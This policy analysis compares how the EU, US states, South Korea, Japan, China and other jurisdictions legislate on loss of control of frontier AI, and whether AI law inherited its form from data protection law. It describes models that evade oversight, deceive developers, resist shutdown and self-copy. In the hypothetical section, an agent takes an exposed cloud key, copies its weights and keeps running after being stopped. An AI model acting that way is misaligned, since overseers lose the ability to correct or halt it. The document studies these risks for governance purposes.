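# Why AI laws outside the European Union rarely address loss of control

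## What a loss-of-control provision is and which laws contain one

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It differs from misuse, where somebody steers the system towards a harmful end, and from an ordinary fault, where the operator notices the error and switches the system off. Concern about it centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which companies train with very large amounts of computing power and other firms build into many products.

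Governments began to pass laws specifically about AI in the 2020s. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best known, and South Korea, Japan, China and several US states also have rules. Most of these laws regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring, lending, policing or making fake sexual images. Few contain a rule about models that their developers can no longer stop. Commentators have variously argued that lawmakers copied data protection law, feared losing investment, relied on companies' promises, lacked the expertise to write such rules, doubted the risk, or had no frontier developer at home to regulate. Judging between these explanations requires first knowing what is missing and from which laws.

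### Loss of control and human oversight

The definition closest to law is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. It describes the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also lists model behaviors that may give rise to this risk, such as evading oversight, deceiving developers, resisting changes to the model's goals and self-copying. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about thirty governments, uses a narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

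Suppose a model keeps working after an instruction to stop, and engineers then cut the power. The Code's definition counts this as an instance of the risk, because the ability to shut the model down proved unreliable. Under the Report's definition, no loss of control has occurred yet. A statutory duty to report "loss of control" would therefore cover the episode under the Code's definition but not under the Report's.

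*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, drawn partly from the Report. The definition covers systems that nobody can reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, systems that resist or circumvent human oversight, and systems that recursively self-improve, meaning they build better versions of themselves. A developer might remain fully in charge of a self-improving system, so the paper's counts, if anything, overstate how often the law deals with loss of control in the narrower sense.

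Many more laws contain a human oversight duty, which requires that a person be able to supervise or override an AI system in a particular use, but such a duty is not by itself a loss-of-control provision. A bank satisfies a human oversight duty if a loan officer can reject a computer's credit score. The duty applies to one decision at a time and rests on the assumption that the software will accept the officer's correction. In a loss of control, that assumption fails. An advertising system that places millions of adverts with no human reviewer is still under control if an engineer can unplug it. Conversely, a laboratory whose staff read every answer a model gives to customers could still lose control of it if, during a training run, the model copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a server elsewhere.

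### Five kinds of provision

A loss-of-control provision is a legal text whose operative terms address loss of control. Schwab and colleagues apply the same test when they code provisions for a risk, excluding those that only cite the risk as background. Loss-of-control provisions come in five kinds.

- A naming clause is a definition or list in a law that includes loss of control among the risks that the law covers. California's statute on frontier models, for instance, lists a model evading "the control of its frontier developer or user" as a form of catastrophic risk.
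- An assessment duty obliges someone to assess the risk of loss of control and to document or publish the result. The same statute obliges the largest developers to publish how they assess the risk that a model gets round oversight mechanisms.
- A reporting duty obliges someone to tell an authority when loss of control has occurred or nearly occurred. A developer in California has 15 days to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.
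- A shutdown duty obliges a developer to keep the ability to stop its model. California's SB 1047, a bill of 2024, would have imposed one had Governor Gavin Newsom not vetoed it.
- A halt power lets a public authority or a court order that a model be stopped. The European Commission's power to have a developer withdraw a model from the EU market comes close.

A law can contain one kind of loss-of-control provision without the others. A naming clause affects conduct only if a duty elsewhere in the law applies to the term it defines. Under a reporting duty, an authority learns of an event that it may have no power to end. A law could also include a shutdown duty without mentioning loss of control, since the ability to stop a model is useful for other reasons. A claim that a law "ignores" loss of control is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies which of these provisions is missing.

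### What the EU texts require

The usual comparison is with the EU, and the EU texts turn out to be more uneven than the comparison suggests.

Article 14 of the AI Act governs high-risk systems, meaning AI in listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Providers must design these systems so that a person overseeing them in use can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and bring them safely to a halt with a "stop" button or something similar. The article is binding law but does not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Its human oversight duty covers a recruitment tool but not the general-purpose model underneath it, and assumes that the system will stop when someone presses the button.

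Recital 110 comes much closer to the subject and is in substance a naming clause. It lists risks that general-purpose models might pose on a large scale, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and explain them. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals impose no duties themselves.

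Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets binding duties for providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the developer may try to rebut the presumption. Providers must test the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents without undue delay to the European AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models; and secure the model against theft and tampering. These duties have applied since August 2025. None of them mentions loss of control, and Article 55 leaves it to other texts to specify which systemic risks a provider must assess.

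Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice. Schwab and colleagues describe its chapter on safety and security as containing a catalogue of risks, from major accidents to loss of control, and a commitment not to proceed with a model whose risks the signatory cannot accept. They conclude that these provisions, the most detailed in their sample, bind only the Code's signatories. Article 55 allows a provider to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the formal presumption of conformity comes only from harmonised standards, and nobody has yet completed one for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, on the reasoning that codes have limited legal effect.

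Two further facts strengthen the EU position. First, the AI Office has enforcement powers under Articles 91 to 93, backed by fines, and Article 93 allows the Commission to have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power concerns the market, so it is not clear that it covers a model that misbehaves in a laboratory before release. Second, the AI Office has hired METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, to help it develop methods for assessing loss-of-control risk. The AI Office, which enforces Article 55, evidently takes the article to cover loss of control, whatever its wording.

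No binding article of the AI Act names loss of control for frontier models, and no EU text explicitly imposes a shutdown duty on their developers. The EU does have a binding duty to assess and report, an enforcement body, and non-binding texts that direct developers to look for loss of control when they carry out that duty.

### The laws elsewhere

The table below shows where the main laws and official frameworks outside the EU stood as of December 2026, with the EU texts in the top row for comparison.

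| Law | Force in December 2026 | Naming clause | Assessment duty | Reporting duty | Shutdown duty | Halt power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act binding, high-risk duties postponed; Code voluntary | Recital 110 and Code only | Yes (Article 55), for systemic risks in general | Yes (Article 55), for serious incidents in general | None for models; stop function for high-risk systems | Withdrawal or recall from the market |
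| California, SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone dies or is hurt; 15 days | None | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes, on California's model | Yes, on California's model | Yes; 72 hours | None | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes, with outside audits, from 2028 | Yes; 72 hours | None | None; filing needed to operate |
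| South Korea, AI Framework Act | Binding | None | General risks only | None in the Act | None | Orders against breaches of the Act |
| Japan | No binding rule for general-purpose models | None | None | None | None | None |
| China, rules on generative AI | Binding | None | Content and security only | Illegal content only | None | Suspension of unlawful services |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | Yes | No duty | No duty | No duty | None |

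### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the only law in force outside the EU that names loss of control. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). It covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

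*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in the legal archive AGORA, mentions loss of control in three places. The first is the opening findings, which list it beside hacking and biological attacks as a catastrophic risk of advanced AI. The next is the definition of catastrophic risk, a "foreseeable and material risk" that the way a frontier developer handles its model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in property losses above one billion dollars. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades "the control of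 its frontier developer or user".

The last point is the definition of a critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report. There are four sorts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, where death or bodily injury results;
- harm that follows when a catastrophic risk comes to pass;
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
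- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

SB 53 does not define "loss of control" or "evading the control", but it limits both by their consequences. If a model copied its weights to an outside server and ran there for a week before engineers found and deleted it, and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The categories for stolen weights and for loss of control both require death or bodily injury, and the category for catastrophic risk requires harm. If the model got out through a security gap that someone had left open, without deceiving the developer, there would be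 nothing to report. A 2026 comparison of SB 53 with the EU Act by Gomez and colleagues, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, likewise found that SB 53 has no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, and no route for escalating a case because the harm would be irreversible.

The assessment duty covers more than the reporting duty. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk from its own internal use of a model, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. This is a serious provision because a loss of control would probably start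 during internal use, but it is weakened by letting the developer itself define the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous.

The framework must cover ten subjects, and the ability to stop a model is not one of them, though a developer might include it among its mitigations. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports and may pass them on, but it cannot order a stop. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Enforcement therefore covers missing paperwork, false statements and failure to follow the developer's own published framework.

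*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims, so that legislators will have better evidence for later laws. On that view, the 2025 law is an early stage and was never meant to fill the empty columns for shutdown and halting. In November 2026 the state was still settling basic questions, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should triage incident reports. The report also urged California to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, which implies that the present triggers may not deliver it.

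New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The governor's amendments brought it close to the Californian text, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* says the two statutes "now share largely identical scope". The main difference is the reporting deadline. New York developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. This was among the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to register developers, charge them fees and issue regulations. That office might one day tighten the definitions without a new statute,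 which is an advantage over California, where the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives its starting date as 1 January 2027, the same as New York's, and notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier safety practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law "closely mirrors" California's framework. In the version that the state Senate engrossed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, including the three forms of catastrophic risk and the requirement of death or bodily injury. The 72 hours run from when the developer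 has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, which is harder to postpone than New York's starting point, the developer "determining" that one occurred. Under that text, the duty to publish a framework and the yearly outside audit start only in 2028. The auditor must see unredacted documents and report any material departure from the developer's obligations.

Under the Illinois text, from January 2027 no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. This clause could halt a model's operation, but only on administrative grounds. A developer that had lost control of a model would still satisfy it by filing the statement on time and paying the fee.

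Joseph Dunne, a research professor at George Washington University, writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) that the three statutes appear to be coordinated. One state chose the wording, and the other two adopted it with a shorter deadline and, in Illinois, an auditor, so it would be unwise to count them as three independent decisions to address loss of control. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, sorts the content of all three under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming among states around publishing safety frameworks, one that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.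 That approach requires only disclosure from developers, so it does not include a shutdown duty.

### South Korea, Japan and China

The evidence from Schwab and colleagues suggests that South Korea is the only country outside the EU to have independently imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. Its AI Framework Act of 2025 and Enforcement Decree of 2026 require risk assessment and risk management. To fall in the regulated class, a model must meet the Decree's threshold of 10^26 operations, a state-of-the-art test and a severity test, so a model that the EU classifies as a systemic risk may fall outside the Korean definition.

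The Korean Act does not name any catastrophic risk. Its terms are general risk, critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. A conscientious developer might well assess loss of control as a threat to infrastructure, but the Act does not require this. It also has no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only Korean reporting provision the study found is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, under which financial companies should tell their supervisor at once when an AI incident threatens to become systemic. The guidelines do not apply to model developers. A draft notification for operators above the compute threshold was out for consultation in July 2026 and may close part of the gap. The Act lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct conduct only if that conduct breaches the Act.

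Japan's 2025 statute on the promotion of AI sets up a national strategy with which companies are expected to cooperate, but it carries no penalties. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese law that covers general-purpose models. They found a procurement guideline for generative AI that applies to companies selling to the government and includes verification before release and again after a major model update. One Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so companies probably feel more pressure to comply than its non-binding status suggests. That pressure helps with loss of control only if the guideline addresses it.

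China addresses loss of control in guidance but not in its binding AI rules. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public. They cover unlawful content, training data and users' rights, and require a security assessment of services that could sway public opinion. Providers that find illegal content must stop generating it and report it, and regulators can suspend services that break the rules. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general article that commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks. The guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in September 2025. The revised version makes preventing loss of control one of its principles, but a company that disregards it breaks no law.

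### The count across twenty jurisdictions

Those few cases were chosen because people discuss them. An August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues, from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, provides a broader check. It covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which the researchers call AI middle powers. These are the EU itself and nineteen states or territories, including Brazil, Canada, India, Kenya, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Five researchers read primary texts between 8 June and the cut-off date of 30 July 2026, and coded each relevant section under four headings: systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and serious incident reporting. If a full search under one heading found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

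Several exclusions limit what can be concluded from the numbers. The study leaves out the United States and China because both host frontier developers, so it does not count SB 53. It also leaves out voluntary commitments by companies, and defence and national security, where governments often act through unpublished instruments.

The study's design is unusually good for finding provisions on loss of control. The researchers treated loss of control, along with help in making weapons of mass destruction, as a "brightline", which meant they included any instrument with a provision on either risk, even if it otherwise discussed AI in general terms. They checked for these provisions before applying the general test of relevance, which tended to exclude such instruments too early. Because they looked specifically for loss of control and still found little, their results are better evidence that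 such provisions are rare than those of a survey that might have overlooked them.

The study covered 101 instruments and 382 provisions and found only eleven risk-assessment provisions that name loss of control, while 29 name general cross-cutting risk and 21 each name fundamental rights and cyber risk. Five of the eleven apply during development, before a model reaches the market, and all five are from the EU. Four others have a public authority assess and monitor the risk but do not require anyone to prevent it. The study found no binding duty to report a near miss, but it set its threshold at realised harm, so it could have missed such a duty in an instrument outside its scope.

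Four of 136 provisions on evaluation cover controllability, meaning whether people can stop or override a system and whether it resists shutdown. Three are in the 2026 AI Assessment Framework of New South Wales, the Australian state, and one is in India's AI Governance Guidelines of 2025. The New South Wales framework comes closest to addressing loss of control. It includes checks on whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation, and it calls for limits on self-replication and for kill switches that work in real time. State government agencies must use the framework, but it doesn't bind the companies that train the models. An agency can refuse to buy a system or switch off its own copy.

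Prohibitions are similarly varied. The ethics documents of the United Arab Emirates prohibit AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, India's guidelines ask for human approval of critical autonomous actions, and the EU Code obliges its signatories not to proceed in certain cases. Their thresholds and triggers all differ. Most of the sample's prohibitions connected with loss of control are Emirati, and nearly all Emirati instruments are non-binding.

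The paper is inconsistent about South Korea. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its section on evaluation treats Article 30 of the Korean Framework Act as a binding provision that applies to the entity that built the model. The detailed section is probably more reliable. The inconsistency does not change the count for loss of control, because the Korean Act names no catastrophic risk.

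The paper acknowledges a larger problem: it built its categories from the EU Act, the OECD and the G7, and then found that the EU covers them best. That choice must account for some of the EU's lead on assessment. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because any text that mentioned the risk could meet the brightline check, whatever its legal tradition.

### How far the absence is real

As far as these sources show, no law in the table, including the EU's, requires the developer of a frontier model to keep the ability to shut it down. Government powers to order a halt are nearly as rare. The EU has one that concerns the market. South Korea and China can stop unlawful conduct or services, and these powers might serve in a crisis, but they were clearly written for other purposes. Governments also hold general powers, such as court injunctions and emergency legislation, that a survey of AI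 law would not count. Any of these powers might be too slow to stop a model already running on someone else's servers.

In December 2026, one law outside the EU had provisions in force that name loss of control, require its assessment and require incident reporting. New York's should join it in January 2027, and Illinois's in 2028, when its duty to publish a framework begins, according to the engrossed text. All three laws are American and use the same definitions. The New York and Illinois laws had produced no frameworks or incident reports by the end of 2026 because neither yet required anyone to file one. Outside the United States and the EU, the sources contain no binding provision that names loss of control. This finding may be incomplete because military authorities could have unpublished rules on runaway systems, and the sample excludes Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which both passed AI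 laws in late 2025.

The EU is also less distinctive than the common contrast implies. California names loss of control in binding law, which the AI Act does not do for general-purpose models. The EU has stronger enforcement, with a duty to assess all systemic risks and an office that can fine those who neglect it. California has no comparable regulator, and its penalties are smaller.

A provision can be missing in four ways, one of which is that it may never have been raised. After South Africa withdrew a draft national policy in April 2026, it had no instrument on general-purpose AI within the scope of the study, and Switzerland had one such instrument. In such places, the lack of a clause on loss of control is not evidence of attitudes to loss of control, because there is scarcely any law that could contain one.

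A provision may also be absent because the government declined a request for it from an adviser, a committee or a group of researchers. Evidence of such refusals appears in consultation responses and committee records, not in enacted texts. Schwab and colleagues used these records only as corroboration, so their confirmed absences do not distinguish legislatures that rejected the idea from those that never heard it. In the United Kingdom, ignorance of the risks cannot be the reason, because its official documents name more of them than those of any other jurisdiction outside the EU framework. They do so only in recommendations, never in a duty on a model's provider.

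Cases in which a provision was drafted and later dropped are the easiest to establish, because they leave a written record. SB 1047 included a full-shutdown requirement when Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 passed a year later without one.

Finally, lawmakers may have left the matter to another instrument. The EU Act left it to the Code, South Korea put incident reporting into guidelines for banks and insurers, and China put loss of control into its governance framework. A reader who searches only the statutes will miss all three. But these instruments are usually weaker than statutes, and a developer who ignores the Chinese framework or declines to sign the European Code breaks no rule about loss of control.

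## The case that AI laws inherited their form from data protection law

By the time governments began to write AI laws, most already had data protection laws, which govern how organisations may collect and use information about people. One explanation for the lack of loss-of-control provisions is that lawmakers built on these laws. Regulators, legal terms and compliance departments already existed, so adding new duties to them was easier than starting afresh. A law built this way has no obvious place for rules about a model that its developer can no longer stop. If so, the provisions could be missing without anyone having opposed them.

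### Path dependence

Political scientists call the mechanism path dependence. Rixen and Viola, in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, complain that writers often use the term to mean little more than that history matters. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses it more strictly for a process in which each step in one direction makes further steps the same way more likely, because the cost of switching rises over time.

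Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds, and after another red to three quarters. The proportions eventually settle at a level that depends mostly on the first few draws, which are random.

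Pierson takes four conditions that produce this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur, and reports Douglass North's argument that institutions meet all of them. They apply fairly easily to regulation. The first is high set-up costs. A data protection authority already has staff, a complaints procedure and the power to fine, all of which a new AI regulator would have to acquire. The older system also took decades to build. *Accountability in AI* (2021) dates the first principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to 1980, the EU's directive to 1995, and the enforceable General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's present law, to 2018. The second condition is learning, since a drafter who writes "impact assessment" can guess how officials and courts will read it. The third is coordination, because there is an advantage in rules that fit with other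 rules. The fourth is expectations, which reinforce the other three, because a legislator who thinks other countries will follow a certain model has a reason to follow it too.

Companies' habits are the least certain part of what carried over from data protection to AI. Schwab and colleagues recount an argument that firms rebuilt their data pipelines, consent systems and storage to satisfy the GDPR, after which running a weaker system elsewhere made no economic sense. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, so companies may have carried over mostly the habit of producing documents.

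Pierson expects path dependence to be stronger in politics than in markets because competition does less to eliminate bad rules, politicians have short time horizons, and institutions usually make the status quo hard to change. Short time horizons should especially discourage provisions whose benefit, if it ever comes, is preventing an accident.

### A law with a person at its centre

Data protection law governs the relationship between an organisation and a person whose data it uses. The organisation must have a lawful reason for using the data, tell the person about it, and correct mistakes. The GDPR also covers automated decisions. If a computer alone refuses somebody a loan, that person can usually demand that a human review the case.

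Data protection law was an understandable starting point for lawmakers working on AI. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that scholars and politicians often compare EU regulation of AI to data protection. It explains that both kinds of law apply to companies such as Google and Amazon and regulate technology sold to consumers, and that machine learning often uses the data that companies collect. The GDPR already regulates parts of AI development and use.

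The analogy works well for a recruitment tool but much less well for a model that has escaped its operator. That failure is between the developer and the model, and need not involve an applicant or customer. A law that gives rights to the person affected by a decision does not apply if there is no decision. Schwab and colleagues found that risk-assessment duties outside the EU mostly concern effects on fundamental rights and general harm to society, rather than what a model can do. They call this "language inherited from data protection", but that is their interpretation of the finished texts. They did not trace how the drafters chose the words.

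### An escaped model under a data-protection-style law

A hypothetical case shows how much of such a law would apply. A company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, to improve chip-design software. The underlying model learned from licensed code and artificial text, so nobody can argue that its weights store information about people. The agent finds an unprotected key to the company's cloud account, copies the weights to rented machines and starts a copy of itself there. Engineers stop the original, but the copy keeps working, and they cannot find all the machines it is using. The copy holds code and test results, and it has made no decision about anyone.

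This is a loss of control under both definitions in the previous section if the engineers have no clear way to get the copy back. The table applies the GDPR's main duties to it.

| Duty or power | What triggers it | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Use of information about an identifiable person | Not triggered |
| Notice and access | A person whose data the company holds | Nobody to inform |
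| Human review | An automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a person | No decision to review |
| Impact assessment | Data processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms | Not required |
| Security of processing | Personal data that needs protection | Not triggered |
| Notification within 72 hours | A breach of personal data | No report due |
| Regulator's power to ban processing | Unlawful processing of personal data | No power to act |

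The answer is the same in every row because every duty applies only when somebody is processing personal data. Adding fines or shortening the deadline would not change that. It would also help little to add the duties that AI laws of this family usually contain, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, explaining a decision or testing for bias, since those apply only when a system deals with people or makes decisions about them.

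The case is artificial, because in practice an escaping model would probably come across some personal data. Suppose that the agent had found the key in an engineer's mailbox. The company would have had to consider notifying the data protection authority within 72 hours. The notification would describe whose data the agent had exposed and the possible consequences for them, and the authority might tell the company to inform the engineer. It could also order the company to stop processing the data, but the company had already tried to stop the copy and failed. The law would have dealt with the exposed mailbox while the model kept running on the rented machines.

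A different parent law might also change the result. India's computer emergency response team requires reports of certain cyber incidents within six hours, and Schwab and colleagues found that it now counts AI-assisted exploitation among them. The stolen key might well have to be reported under such a rule, though not under financial supervision. Schwab and colleagues note more generally that even a very serious AI failure might go unreported if nobody's data leaked, no service went down and no payment looked suspicious.

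### Borrowed regulators and reporting routes

The study also has the best figures on how far governments have relied on older institutions. Its texts name 144 public bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI. Governments created 31 of these specifically for AI. The other 113, almost four in five of the total, predate AI governance. Of these, 84 have since acquired a formal AI mandate and 29 deal with AI without one.

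The same 144 institutions include 53 ministries and departments, 33 sectoral regulators such as financial supervisors, and 21 advisory bodies. Only 15, about one in ten, are data protection authorities, and nine are dedicated AI regulators. The figures support the claim that governments borrowed institutions, but not that they borrowed mainly from data protection.

These figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Governments give most new subjects to existing ministries, so a count of the bodies that deal with drones or electric scooters might give a similar proportion. An old ministry can adopt a new kind of rule, so one can infer little from its age about the form of the law it administers. Schwab and colleagues themselves offer reliance on older institutions only as a hypothesis about why the laws take the form they do, and leave it for further research.

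About 48 percent of all the bodies have enforcement powers, but only four of the 31 created for AI do, and one of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill. A legislature that wants its rule enforced soon therefore has a practical reason to give it to an older regulator. Financial supervisors, for example, already have banks on their registers, and the banks answer their letters. In the United Arab Emirates, an institution that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence. But financial supervisors have no such relationship with the developers of the AI models that banks use.

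Reporting rules show more directly how the conditions that trigger an older legal duty carry over to AI. Of the study's 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, eight use channels that already existed under four older regimes: financial crime, cyber incidents, breach notification under data protection and health law, and online safety. Seven of the eight are in guidance. Reusing a channel has advantages, because the recipient is known and companies are used to reporting to it. But the channel normally keeps its old trigger, and none of the four regimes arose to deal with software that its owner cannot stop. At least ten of the 27 provisions instead create a channel specifically for AI, including all five in the EU.

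### Brazil's bill and its parent

The link to data protection law is clearer in Brazil. *Brazil's AI Act*, a comparison by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, describes the country's 2018 general data protection law as consciously modelled on the GDPR. When a commission began work on a legislative proposal for AI in February 2022, scholars were already connecting the two subjects. In *AI Regulation in Brazil*, Belli, Gaspar and Curzi (2022) examined the emerging framework together with the data protection law and urged lawmakers to learn from experience with that law. Belli's presentation *Good and Bad Practices in AI Regulation* gives the same advice, "use what already exists", and lists transparency, fairness, and data protection and security by design as the points on which AI rules should converge.

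Discussion of the bill concerned the same issues. *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* bases the case for a law on Brazil's inequality, which automated systems can make worse for poor and Black Brazilians. In June 2022 the president of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, an organisation that works on data policy, testified at a Senate seminar on transparency, bias and due process in automated decisions. Mendonça and Rielli report in *Insights into Brazil's AI Bill and its Interaction with Data Protection Law* that after the bill, PL 2338, appeared in 2023, the national data protection authority held a webinar on how the bill would interact with data protection law. These were reasonable priorities, since Brazilians were already encountering such systems in banks and police work, but they don't lead naturally to the question of what a developer should do if its model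 resists shutdown.

The effect is visible in one exemption in Brazil's AI bill. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, which analyses the version prepared for the Senate's vote, the protection of fundamental rights guides the bill, and the bill exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, provided that developers observe consumer, environmental and data protection law. If the chip-design agent escaped during such work, the company would still be subject to data protection law, but not to the AI law or any of the duties in the table.

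The bill nevertheless goes beyond data protection. Schwab and colleagues found that it would require risk assessment before release and reporting of serious incidents, and they place it among the few texts outside the EU that would bind model providers if enacted. It remained in committee at the end of July 2026. But none of the Brazilian duties to assess risk before release mentions loss of control. In the study's sample, only EU texts include it in such duties.

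### The EU, California and China

The EU, California, Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom all have data protection laws, so that shared tradition cannot by itself explain why only the first two address loss of control. If a strong data protection tradition kept the risk out of AI law, the EU would be the least likely to address it, because it wrote the GDPR, which Brazil and others followed. Yet the EU has a binding duty to assess systemic risk and a Code of Practice that names loss of control. California has had a consumer privacy statute since 2018, and it is the only place outside the EU whose law in force names the risk.

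A defender of the explanation can answer that the AI Act does not really descend from the GDPR. Schwab and colleagues describe its prohibitions as part of a product safety system that sorts AI by degree of risk, and many of its requirements, such as conformity assessment and harmonised standards, also appear in the regulation of machines and toys. Machine safety rules ordinarily require a stop button, which may be why the Act requires one in its part on high-risk systems and not in its part on general-purpose models. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) goes further. It describes the EU's rules as a project of institutional stability, shaped by the region's regulatory history and geopolitical position, and argues that concern for rights is not the main driver of EU policy. If that is right, inheritance matters a great deal in Europe, but it extends well beyond data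 protection.

China's AI rules also took their form from earlier law. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) lists provisions on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", the artificial production of images, sound and text, alongside the Interim Measures on generative AI. The full title of the deep-synthesis provisions refers to "Internet Information Services", the category through which the state already supervised what people publish online. China also has a personal information law, but the duties on AI services to police unlawful content plainly come from the control of online speech. The escaped chip-design agent would again trigger no duties under the Interim Measures, because it offers no service to the public and produces no forbidden content. Rules derived from speech control therefore leave the same gap as rules derived from data protection.

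AI laws more likely took their form from whatever existing law was closest than from data protection law alone. The study's 127 prohibitions fit this explanation well. Ninety forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. They are most common in areas where criminal law or online safety law already applied, such as child protection, and least common where no earlier law did. Legislators had no existing rule to extend to loss of control of a model, because it is not an old offence committed with a new tool.

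But some older laws do address hazards that may get out of control. Operators of nuclear reactors must be able to shut them down, and chemical plants in the EU come under the Seveso rules on major accidents. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed a Seveso-style regime for the most capable AI models, with standing safety reports and an early warning system. Schwab and colleagues found nothing like it in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Since a suitable precedent was available, inheritance from data protection law can explain the omission only if the choice of precedent depended on who drafted the AI laws. Ministries and regulators that deal with data, online services and finance are more likely to look to their own statutes than to rules for chemical plants.

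### Inheritance as a default

Path dependence in Pierson's sense allows for this kind of variation. He adopts the definition of the political scientist Margaret Levi, who compares a country's path to a tree. A climber tends to follow the branch on which she began, but she can turn back or clamber across to another. In AI law, the inherited form would be the default, and a legislature could depart from it with extra effort.

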